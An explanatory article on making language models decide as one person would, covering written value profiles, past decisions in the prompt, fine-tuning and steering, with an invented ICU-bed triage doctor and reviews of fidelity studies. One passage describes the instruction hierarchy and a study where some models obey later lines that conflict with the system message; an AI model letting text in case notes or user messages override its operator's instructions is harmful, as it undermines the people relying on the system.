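# Prompting, fine-tuning or steering a language model to follow one person's judgment

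## What it means to make a model decide as one person would

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If someone asks it which of two patients should get a hospital's last intensive-care bed, its answer will reflect an enormous body of text and the developer's later training rather than any one person's judgment. There are several ways to make the model answer as a particular person would, and people have begun to find uses for them.

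The medical use has been discussed the longest. When a patient can no longer make decisions, a relative usually has to choose as the patient would have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a proposal to help the relative with a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data. In law, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues trained a separate machine-learning model for each judge in misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, to see whether the judges already follow predictable rules (*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, 2026). Some teams at Uber rehearse their presentations with "Dara AI", a copy of the chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi, according to HCAMag's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO to practice pitches*. Meta is working on an animated Mark Zuckerberg that would talk with employees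 in his place. The project was still at an early stage in April 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*.

The target person is the person whose judgment the model should follow. A decision profile is any record or description of how that person decides, such as their stated values, the weight they give to different considerations, or their past decisions. Conditioning means making the model's output depend on a decision profile, by any method.

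Dr Rao, an invented target person, is an intensive-care doctor who has decided 40 times who gets the last free bed. A file records the candidates and her choice each time. She gives most weight to how much the bed would improve a patient's chance of survival, some weight to dependants, and none to age. Her hospital would like a model that decides as she would.

### Where the profile can enter

Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then recalculates these lists using the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The results of these calculations are called activations. They exist only while the model runs and vary with the input, while the weights stay the same. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software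 picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

If the text describes two patients and asks for a single letter, the decision depends on the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B". Current models often write out some reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning is likewise chosen according to the probabilities of the possible tokens. To get Dr Rao's answer, one has to change these probabilities or have something other than the model make the decision.

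The easiest thing to change is the text given to the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, and developers train the model to follow them. The hospital could write Dr Rao's priorities there in plain English. Few-shot examples are solved cases placed in the prompt for the model to imitate, without changing its weights. Here they would be some of the 40 rulings.

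Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples that changes either a model's weights or a small set of added weights called an adapter. The most common kind of adapter is called LoRA. With an adapter, the model's original weights stay fixed, and an operator can store and swap the adapter separately, so a hospital could keep one model and a different adapter for each doctor.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, while it runs, usually by adding a vector of the same length. If *h* is the activation at some layer and *v* is a vector representing, say, concern for dependants, the model continues with *h* + α*v* instead of *h*. The multiplier α is called the steering strength.

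Finally, the hospital can keep an explicit decision rule outside the language model. The rule is a readable formula or small statistical model of the target person's choices. The language model might still read the case notes and draft the letter to the family, but the rule selects the patient.

These categories overlap somewhat. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether the adaptation happens during training or while the model runs. It classes a steering vector learned separately for each user as a training method, even though the vector changes the activations at run time. The survey also covers techniques that adjust the output probabilities directly. Many of these use a second model to score or correct the candidates, and that model has to get the person's preferences through one of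 the options above.

### Sounding like someone, predicting them, deciding for them

Meta is training its Zuckerberg character on his mannerisms, tone and public statements, and plans to add his image and voice. Most of that is style. A copy could have all of it and still approve a project that the real Zuckerberg would kill. Conversely, a bare column of yeses and noes, with no trace of his voice, could match every decision he makes. (The company has drawn on his recent thinking about strategy as well, so the character may turn out to be more than a likeness. The Irish Times gives its purpose as making employees feel more connected to the founder.)

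Simulating a person is easily confused with seeming human or with pleasing that person. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, separates fidelity to a target person from generic human-likeness and argues that neither implies the other. A chatbot can pass for human while resembling no one in particular. The methods that Xie and colleagues survey are meant to please the user. They search for the responses that score highest on a function measuring how well a response satisfies a given user. The response that satisfies Dr Rao best may be one she would never have given herself, for example if she values an assistant that argues with her.

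A prediction succeeds if it matches the person's answer. Teams use the "Dara AI" for prediction because they want to know what Khosrowshahi will say, and he still hears the real pitch afterwards. In a delegated decision, the model's answer takes effect in place of the person's. The same conditioned model could serve both purposes, but delegation also needs an argument for acting on the model's answer. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides substituted judgment, the principle that a surrogate should decide as the patient would have, into a question (what would this patient have chosen?) and a moral claim (one ought to act on the answer). A better model helps answer the question but cannot establish the claim, though frequent wrong answers may undermine it. Surrogates misjudge patients' end-of-life preferences in a third or more of cases, according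 to a systematic review the paper cites, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that deferring to such guesses does much for the patient's autonomy.

The aims of predicting a person's decisions and deciding on their behalf can conflict. Suppose Dr Rao becomes erratic at the end of a night shift. A model built to predict her should become erratic at the same hour, but a model that rules on her behalf probably shouldn't, because she would disown erratic rulings in the morning.

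Some critics of preference prediction also argue that correctly guessing a patient's choice from statistics about similar people is not enough, because respecting the patient means deciding for the reasons that patient would have relied on. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody can say why. That seems right for a single choice with a known answer. It seems less convincing for delegation, where the model will face cases that nobody has checked, and matching the person's choice in one case for the wrong reasons gives little assurance that the model will match it in the next.

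Delegation can be partial, and most serious proposals stop well short of handing over the decision. Earp and colleagues want their predictor used alongside relatives and clinicians in most contexts. The Singapore team developing one such predictor calls it a "patient co-pilot" and, on NUS Medicine's page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, describes a tool that shows which values drive each recommendation. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents for planning one's future medical care, places the possibilities on two axes, the agent's autonomy and the human's control, and calls for oversight of when such an agent starts and stops. Brunet uses the term "delegate" for a deliberately limited version, a partial copy with one task and a bounded lifespan.

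We can set style aside from here. Predicting a person's decisions and delegating decisions to a model both depend on how closely the model matches the person, which takes more care to measure than one might expect.

### How to score the match

Fidelity is how often the conditioned model gives the answer the target person gave. To measure it, researchers need answers from the real person that the model has not seen. These are close to impossible to get from incapacitated patients because nobody can ask them, and Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may no longer think as they did before. Researchers usually put hypothetical cases to people who can still answer instead, and compare their answers with the model's.

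The simplest score is raw agreement, the percentage of the model's answers that match the person's. It is hard to interpret without a comparison. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the most comparison figures, from simulations of 1,052 American adults. With a transcript of a two-hour interview in its prompt, a model matched 69.4% of the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing would have matched 35%.

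Random guessing is easy to beat, though. The most-common-answer baseline, which predicts the sample's most common answer for everybody, scored 59.3%. For the demographics-only baseline, a model is given a few background facts, such as age, gender, race and political orientation, but no interview and no answers to the rest of the survey. It scored 60.4%, only 1.1 points better.

A model shouldn't be expected to match a person's answers 100% of the time, because people misread questions and change their minds, and some hold no firm view to begin with. Park and colleagues therefore asked the same participants the same questions two weeks later and found that they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. This test-retest agreement is a practical benchmark for a model's fidelity.

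Researchers combine these numbers in two ways. Write *A* for the model's raw agreement, *R* for test-retest agreement and *B* for a baseline:

Normalised accuracy = *A* / *R*

Share of the gap closed = (*A* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*)

The table applies both formulas to the raw figures from Park and colleagues, with the most common answer as the baseline.

| Source of the answers | Raw agreement | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
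|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Model with interview transcript | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

The model given demographics has learned almost nothing about the person beyond what a popularity count would supply, yet its normalised accuracy of 0.76 looks high because the ratio is measured from zero. Even random guessing scores 0.44. Subtracting a baseline removes the credit that any method would get. The interview model has a normalised accuracy of 0.87, but it covers only half the distance from the popularity baseline to a perfect score. The choice of baseline also needs to be stated, because the same model closes 47% of the gap when measured from demographics.

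The ratio is also easy to misquote as raw accuracy. Earp and colleagues cite an accuracy of "about 85%" from an earlier version of the interview study, but that figure was a ratio to test-retest agreement. Raw agreement in the current version is the 69.4% given above.

Some studies measure how close a model's answers are to the person's instead of counting exact matches, which raises every score. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) explains that a model scores 0.833 on such a measure when it answers 6 and the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The paper also reports results from Peng and colleagues, whose model scored 0.748 with a full profile of a person, 0.746 with a short list of demographics, and 0.734 with an empty profile. The full profile added only 0.014 over the empty one, so reporting 0.748 alone would make the profile seem much more useful than it was.

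Test-retest agreement is not an upper limit on how often a model can match a person. Suppose that on a certain kind of case Dr Rao picks the patient with dependants nine times in ten, with the exceptions occurring at random. Her rulings on two separate occasions will then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always picks the patient with dependants will match her rulings 90% of the time, more often than she matches her own. A score above 1 on either formula is therefore possible and does not necessarily mean there is an error.

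Fidelity estimates for a single person are also imprecise. If a model matched 30 of Dr Rao's 40 rulings, its fidelity would be 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. That range assumes all 40 rulings are available for testing, but any ruling used to build the imitation is no longer a fair test of it. Xie and colleagues note that one user's interactions are also frequently too few for a model to learn much from.

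The model's agreement with the doctor should be compared with that of a model given no profile of her. That model may already match most of her rulings, because most intensive-care doctors would give the bed to a patient who stands to gain far more from it. The informative rulings are the ones where she disagrees with her colleagues, perhaps because dependants tipped a close case, or because others would have favoured the younger patient and she did not. NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype of its co-pilot. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how well a model without profiles would have done on the same scenarios, and how consistent the participants' own choices are.

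Supporters of the various methods disagree about how much fidelity each can reach, how finely one can adjust it, and whether it holds up under distribution shift, when new cases differ from those used to build or tune the imitation. They also disagree about how much trait leakage each method causes, meaning changes in the model's behaviour that the decision profile did not specify, and about its auditability, meaning how far an outsider can establish what profile a model was given and whether its decisions follow it. No study appears to have tested all the methods on the same real people. The evidence comes from separate work on survey respondents, patients, judges and tests of personality traits, and a result for one group may not apply to a doctor with 40 rulings.

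## The case for a written profile in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model Dr Rao's judgment is to describe what she cares about in the system prompt and ask the model to decide accordingly. Supporters of this method point out that a capable model has already learned what "dependants" and "chance of survival" mean, and that its training text contained plenty of argument about who should get scarce treatment. It lacks only which considerations matter to this doctor, and how much. A paragraph might be enough to supply that, whereas forty rulings are few for training a model.

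A written profile is also quick to change and easy to undo. If Dr Rao changes her mind about dependants, she can edit a sentence. Deleting the profile restores the original model, because the weights never changed. She can also read the profile and object to what it says, which she could hardly do with an adapter or a steering vector.

Better models will probably still need such profiles. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's essay about the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics but does not settle which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values. A model could be an excellent physician and still have no way of knowing that Dr Rao takes dependants into account and the consultant on the next shift does not.

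### How a system prompt acts

A chat model receives the system prompt and the conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show each message's role. At every layer, the calculation for a later token can use the activations of earlier tokens. The description of Dr Rao therefore influences the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B".

Any earlier text has that kind of influence, but the system prompt gets its special standing from training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking that OpenAI trains into its models. System messages, which come from the model's provider, rank highest, followed by messages from the application's developer, the user's messages, and the results of tools such as search engines. When two messages conflict, the model should follow the higher one. If a system message forbids revealing a PIN and a user asks for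 it, the model should refuse. Under this scheme the hospital would be the developer, and its developer message would serve as the system prompt. The ranking ought to stop a line in the case notes, such as "the family insists that he goes first", from overriding Dr Rao's priorities.

In practice, models sometimes fail to follow the ranking. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 models with downloadable weights. When a policy placed first, in the system message, conflicted with a later line, every model from Alibaba's Qwen families followed the later line in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy when they acted on either instruction. A profile also cannot override everything above it. OpenAI lets developers and users change its defaults, but not a smaller set of hard rules.

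Within those limits, short instructions can have visible effects. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that even one sentence assigning the model a role changes its behaviour and tone. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains how developers can append a new system message partway through a conversation, so the hospital could amend a profile without starting again. But a role such as "intensive-care doctor" fits Dr Rao's colleagues equally well, so her profile has to contain much more.

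### What to write down

A profile can be a list of attributes with scores, a short narrative, or raw material such as the interview transcripts that Park and colleagues used. A narrative for Dr Rao might read:

> Decide which patient gets the last intensive-care bed as Dr Rao would. She gives most weight to how much the bed would improve a patient's chance of survival. She gives some weight to whether anyone depends on the patient, such as young children or a disabled partner. She gives no weight to age, except where it changes the chance of survival.

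Suppose the bed would raise one patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and another's by 24, and the second patient has two small children. The profile doesn't settle the case, because "most weight" and "some weight" leave open whether two children outweigh six points. The model will still choose, using its own defaults. A better profile would state how many points Dr Rao would give up to favour a patient with young children, for example up to ten. She may never have thought about it in those terms, so somebody would have to ask her.

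Alternatively, a model can write the profile from a record of past answers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one model read some of a person's ratings, on matters such as toxic comments and moral questions, and describe the values behind them. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from that description. To find out how much the description had kept, they compared three prediction losses, where a loss is higher the less probability the model gave to the person's actual answers:

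Information kept = (*L*₀ − *L*ₚ) / (*L*₀ − *L*ₑ)

Here *L*₀ is the loss with no information about the person, *L*ₚ the loss with the written profile, and *L*ₑ the loss with the ratings the first model used to write the profile. The best profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information on all four large datasets. They also predicted better than demographics, except on a survey of political opinion, where party affiliation is very informative. However, the second model had been fine-tuned to read profiles, so an ordinary model given the same text in its prompt might predict less accurately.

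*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary prompting throughout. Its system, NARRIVA, drafts five profiles from a person's survey answers, checks how well each predicts those same answers, keeps the best and revises it based on its mistakes, for up to three rounds. In a survey about sharing data with smart home assistants, the profiles predicted new answers about as well as the raw answers did, and averaged 431 tokens instead of 8,920.

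Some people are much easier to describe than others. The respondents whom NARRIVA predicted well tended to follow firm rules, such as never sharing biometric data. One respondent it predicted badly let almost everyone in the household except their partner see the addresses from a ride-sharing app. A short profile will probably suit Dr Rao if she decides by a few stable priorities, but less well if her rulings have many exceptions.

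### Setting a value high or low

Medical triage is a more direct test of whether models act on values stated in words. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, using 62 invented scenarios that cognitive scientists wrote around six attributes of a decision-maker.

| Attribute | What a decision-maker with a high setting does | Scenarios |
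|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Keeps to the rules even where an exception looks sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Values nobody more for their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a narrower range of outcomes, even at some cost in expected benefit | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who were helping others or were blameless for their injuries | 12 |
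| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even if some go without care | 21 |

In one scenario, a paramedic has loaded a wounded man into the only ambulance when she learns that he is an armed robber. The shop clerk he shot is hurt just as badly, and the ambulance has room for only one of them. Leaving with the robber counts as high continuing care, and swapping him for the clerk counts as low. The system prompt defines the attribute, describes what it looks like at the high or low setting, and instructs the model to decide that way. The score is the percentage of choices that match the requested label.

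With no attribute described in the prompt, Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, matched the high labels 49.4% of the time and the low labels 50.6%. Adding the description raised these figures to 79.6% and 76.1%. Hu and colleagues then sampled five answers under the requested description and five under its opposite, and counted the second set as votes against. That raised the scores to 83.0% and 86.4%. Sampling five answers under the requested description alone did not improve the scores, so the gain seems to have come from the contrast with the opposite description. The smallest models were less reliable, and Falcon 7B did no better with the description than without it.

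The same group continued the work with ALIGN (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a system that lets a user swap models and attributes and compare the resulting decisions side by side. In one scenario, a car has hit both a thief and the person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. With no attribute set, the model treated the thief first. With moral desert set high, it treated the other person first and cited that person's "moral merit". Across four newer models, average accuracy was between 66% and 75% with the description and about 50% without it. A model that gives the same answer whether the target is high or low will be right about half the time. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, scored 74.1%, and one a tenth of its size scored 75.0%. This is slight evidence against the idea that more capable models follow stated values better, although 62 scenarios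 are too few for small differences to mean much.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can work out which option "high moral desert" favours and then choose it. But neither study tried to match a particular person's judgment. The scenario authors assigned the labels and meant them to be obvious, so a high score does not measure how often the model would agree with a real doctor. Both studies also set one attribute at a time, whereas Dr Rao's hard cases are hard because two of her priorities conflict. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that personalising a model may need methods that handle several attributes together. None of the six attributes covers dependants, so the hospital would have to write its own definition.

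Definitions are easy to get wrong. The instruction for low risk aversion in the 2024 study is contradictory because it requires a superior expected outcome "even if the total expected value is lower". However, anyone who reads the prompt can spot the mistake.

### Fourteen numbers for a Supreme Court justice

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) presents LePhilBench, a benchmark that tests written profiles on real decision-makers and on much more recent models. The researchers collected 489 US Supreme Court cases decided between December 2005 and June 2025, each with one dissent and one opinion of the Court, which gives the majority's decision and reasons. From these they chose 110 test cases, ten for each of eleven justices: the five most recent in which the justice wrote for the Court and the five most recent in which the justice wrote the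 dissent.

A law professor helped design fourteen dimensions, each a choice between two opposing views. One is whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose, and another is whether the meaning of the Constitution is fixed or evolves. To build a profile, a model reads the justice's earlier opinions and marks each one on every dimension as −1 for the first view, +1 for the second, or 0 if it is unclear. The justice's score on a dimension is the average of the nonzero marks. If six earlier opinions lean towards the text, two towards the purpose and two are unclear, the score is (−6 + 2) / 8 = −0.5.

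The model then receives the facts of a new case, a yes-or-no legal question, the fourteen scores and an explanation of what they mean, and has to predict the justice's answer. The prompt leaves out the justice's name and whether the justice was in the majority or dissented. Without a profile, accuracy is 50% by construction, because the two opinions in a case have identical prompts but opposite answers.

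With profiles, the ten models averaged 61.7%. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 71.2%, and GPT-5.6-Luna did worst at 51.5%, hardly better than with no profile. Scores differed greatly between the two kinds of opinion.

| Average accuracy of the ten models | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions of the Court | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Dissents | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Overall | 50.0% | 61.7% |

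Without a profile, the models chose the Court's side 91% of the time. They chose it 59% of the time when given a dissenter's profile and 83% when given the profile of the opinion's author. Perfect profiles would have produced 0% for dissenters and 100% for authors. The profiles moved the models about a third of the way from their default to the dissenters' answers, but made their predictions about the majority's authors less accurate. Overall accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the dissenter and author rates, so a gap of 23.5 points gives 61.7%.

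The dissents are most like the rulings where Dr Rao disagrees with her colleagues. The profiles helped far more on dissents than anywhere else, but the models still got most dissents wrong.

The figure may not apply directly to Dr Rao. Zheng and colleagues think that the models' default comes mostly from memorised Court decisions. Nobody has published Dr Rao's rulings, so her profile would not have to override a memorised outcome, although a model might still lean towards what most doctors would do. Memorisation could also have inflated the result, because a model may be able to identify a well-known justice from fourteen scores and a set of facts, even without the name. The study cannot rule this out. The prompt also told the models to use the profile only where it was legally relevant, and a firmer instruction might have moved them further. Half of the test items are dissents and every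 case divided the Court, so the test is harder than predicting a justice's votes across an ordinary term.

Changes to how the researchers calculated the scores made little difference. Giving more weight to recent opinions raised the average gain over no profile from 11.7 to 11.9 points, and adding opinions that the justice had joined but not written raised it to 12.7. The profiles still added about 10 points without the dimension closest to political ideology, so the gain did not depend on ideology alone. The gain varied much more by model, from 1.5 to 21.2 points.

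The scores are also rough. When three people with legal training marked the test opinions on the same dimensions, any two of them agreed only 69% of the time, and the best models agreed with them about as often. A profile built from these scores may therefore miss some of the differences between justices.

### What people cannot put into words

Critics of written profiles say that a description leaves out whatever the person cannot put into words. Dr Rao may believe that she ignores age even though her rulings favour the young. Psychologists have long raised this worry, going back to an influential paper in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and invent explanations afterwards.

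Newer evidence is more favorable to self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned money for accuracy, described that participant's process less accurately than the participant did. This is a reason to ask Dr Rao about her priorities even if the hospital has her whole file.

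These correlations are at the favourable end. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier research comparing weights obtained in different ways, such as from people's reports and from their choices. The task in the newer experiments was also easy in some respects. Participants described choices they had just made, using attributes the researchers had listed, and about half of those choosing homes had relied on a single attribute. They were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had added everything up or used a shortcut, and a profile like the one drafted above also leaves this out.

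What people are asked to describe also matters a great deal. In the smart-assistant survey, Fawaz and colleagues predicted up to 87% of a person's other decisions from profiles built on answers about concrete data-sharing decisions. Accuracy fell to 67% with profiles built on general attitudes to privacy and security, which are the same kind of statement as "I care about fairness."

Supporters can reply that these are faults of short and vague descriptions, and that a longer self-report recovers some of what is missing. The interviews that Park and colleagues used did much better than a few background facts. A good interviewer would put specific cases to Dr Rao, ask how many points of survival two children are worth, and compare her answers with the 40 rulings. If the rulings favour younger patients, a profile meant to predict her decisions should include that preference. But if the model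 is meant to decide on her behalf, she may prefer to leave the sentence about age as it stands and have the model follow it more closely than she has.

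## The case for showing the model past decisions

Supporters of few-shot examples argue that people's choices show their judgment, including exceptions they would never think to mention, and that a capable model can infer the pattern from those choices. If Dr Rao believes that she ignores age but her rulings favour the young, a profile written from her own account will leave this out, while the 40 cases in her file may reveal it. The method also takes little work, because the file already exists, 40 short rulings fit easily into a prompt, and the model needs no training. If Dr Rao changes her mind, she can delete the rulings she no longer stands by.

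Sorensen and colleagues found some evidence that past choices are informative. Adding a person's earlier ratings to the prompt significantly improved predictions on all four of their large datasets, generally by more than the value profiles did, although they had fine-tuned the predicting model here too.

Past decisions can also mislead the model. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that records of preferences mix a person's stable traits with the circumstances of each occasion. For example, Dr Rao may once have passed over the patient who stood to gain more because another hospital had offered him a bed. If the file leaves out that offer, the model gets an example of a preference she doesn't have.

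### How a model learns from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt and apply it to a new case without any change to its weights. Past rulings in the prompt influence the answer through the same calculations as a written profile. Models acquire this ability in training, because much of the text they learn from contains lists, tables and exercises in which earlier entries help predict later ones. Nothing carries over to the next conversation, so the hospital has to supply the rulings every time.

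Suppose the prompt contains three of Dr Rao's rulings. The "gain" is how many percentage points the bed would add to the patient's chance of survival.

| Patient A | Patient B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age 34, gain 40, no dependants | Age 71, gain 15, no dependants | A |
| Age 66, gain 30, no dependants | Age 41, gain 24, two small children | B |
| Age 52, gain 35, no dependants | Age 60, gain 20, disabled partner | A |

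She may be choosing the patient with the larger gain, unless only the other patient has dependants and the gap is ten points or less. Or she may be choosing the younger patient. Both rules fit all three rulings, but they give different answers for a 70-year-old with a gain of 30 and a 35-year-old with a gain of 18, neither with dependants. Forty rulings could leave the same doubt if the younger patients in her unit usually gain more from a bed or have small children.

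Bayes' theorem gives the ideal way to learn from such a record:

P(rule | rulings) ∝ P(rulings | rule) × P(rule)

If each rule starts with a probability of 50% and Dr Rao follows her real rule nine times in ten, the three rulings leave the probabilities at 50%, because both rules predict them equally well. Even thirty such rulings would change nothing. In a case where the rules disagree, a single ruling in favour of the 70-year-old raises the first rule's probability to 90%, and a second ruling of that kind raises it to almost 99%.

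*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) treats this kind of updating as optimal in a task where an assistant recommends flights. After each round, the assistant learns which flight the user liked best and must infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. But an ordinary language model won't necessarily update this way. It might pick up the rule about age, or the fact that two of the three answers were "A".

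### Which examples, and in what order

The hospital could put all 40 rulings in the prompt or select some for each new case. A common way to select them is retrieval, in which software turns every case into a vector and inserts the past cases whose vectors are closest to the new one's. But two cases of pneumonia may have similar vectors even if one ruling depended on the patient's children and the other did not. Picking examples at random avoids that problem but makes the results less predictable.

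The order in which information is presented can also change a model's answer. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models for their own choices between two patients who needed a kidney. Describing Patient B before Patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in 36% of the cases, and shuffling the sequence of cases changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 43%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences never changed. Nearly all the changes occurred when the patients had different numbers of dependants, which is a problem for anyone using a model to imitate Dr Rao. The hospital could ask every question twice, swapping the order of the patients the second time, and treat a changed answer as a warning.

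More examples do not always help. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024), a GPT model's recommendations improved on average as it received longer histories, but for most types of preference they were hardly better with 125 past choices than with five.

### Results from patients, real and synthetic

P4-DT, an August 2026 study of 12 patients and their surrogates (the people who would decide for them), is the best result for supporters. The system matched the patients' decisions 81.7% of the time. The surrogates matched them 55.0% of the time on their own and 61.7% with the system's help, so most of the system's advantage disappeared when surrogates made the final decision. The low score for unaided surrogates is not unusual. Howard et al. report accuracy of 54% to 68% in studies where surrogates guessed whether a relative would accept a hypothetical treatment. Random guessing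 would score 50%.

Twelve patients is a very small sample. All three percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 60 (49, 33 and 37), so there may have been only five test decisions per patient. If so, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 89%, which is still above the surrogates' scores. The patients' decisions in scenarios, together with their free-text answers, added 15 points over ratings of their values alone. This suggests that concrete material is more useful than abstract ratings, but it doesn't show that choices alone would help, because the choices and free text were tested together.

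In a larger experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 correctly predicted 53% of the held-out choices after seeing five examples and 64% after ten. Accuracy then rose more slowly, reaching about 70% with 28 examples. Choosing the 28 at random instead of using a fixed set made little difference to average accuracy but increased the variation.

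It is unclear how much of this was learning about individuals. A later study by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describes earlier work with about 70% accuracy as using homogeneous preference data. If that refers to the cancer experiment, GPT-4 may mostly have learned what all 50 synthetic patients had in common. The later study used 605 synthetic kidney patients whose preferences differed. GPT-4 correctly predicted 75.5% of their held-out choices from one past choice, 78.2% from three and 80.0% from five. The high score after one example suggests that many of the questions were easy, and four more examples added only 4.5 percentage points.

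### Twenty kidney decisions

Dickerson and colleagues ran a harder test, using data from 132 real people who had each made 40 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers showed a model 20 of one person's decisions and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the 20 decisions the model had been shown.

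| Predictor | Without examples | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Average of all eight language models | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 76.6% |
| Small network fitted to the person | – | 82.4% |

Four of the eight models improved and four got worse. When respondents could also choose to flip a coin, the average rose from 46.5% to 47.8%, while the network reached 76.1%.

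The fitted network's result is relevant even to someone who doesn't want to use one, because it shows that 20 bare choices contained enough information to predict a person well and that the language models failed to extract it. This is close to Dr Rao's situation, including the dependants.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, found something similar in seven datasets of real people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. They compared a language model given a person's past choices in its prompt with a statistical model that started from a language model's guess about the person and updated it using the same choices. The prompted language model was never significantly more accurate than the statistical model, and on some data it was up to 18 points less accurate.

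### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. GPT-4's 64% after ten examples looks like a success because it started near 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's 64.2% after 20 looks like a failure because a network scored 82.4%. The patients and questions differed, so the similar scores may be a coincidence. Even so, a learning curve alone cannot show how much of the record a model has used.

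Newer models may be better at using past decisions. In the kidney study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, gained the most, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gained a point while the ordinary V3 lost more than five. All eight models in that study are now old, and today's best might do much better. However, a study of anti-smoking messages suggests that the task matters at least as much as the model.

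*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young smokers, who had each rated ten messages on five-point scales, for example for how much a message would help them quit. Adding examples of other people's ratings to the prompt improved accuracy by at most four points. Prompts that included seven of the person's own ratings, along with their background, were on average about 12 points more accurate than prompts without those ratings, and the best models predicted 45% to 49% of the remaining ratings exactly. Some of the less accurate prompts also contained all 23 background facts, so the gain probably came mostly from the person's own ratings.

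Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. Showing it twenty kidney decisions improved its predictions by one point. Given seven message ratings and a background profile, it reached 44% on the quality of a message's content, whereas no model averaged above 32% without examples.

The smaller record helped more, so the number of examples cannot explain this difference. A likelier explanation is that the smokers' ratings were easier to copy. Some people give nearly everything a four or a five, and seven ratings are enough to show it. A model can then predict another high rating without understanding what the person likes about a message. Han and colleagues note that people use rating scales differently, but they did not test this explanation by comparing their results with simply repeating each person's usual rating. The kidney task has no similar pattern to copy. Knowing that someone chose "A" last time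 does not help predict their choice between the next pair of patients, so the model has to work out how the person weighs age against drinking and dependants.

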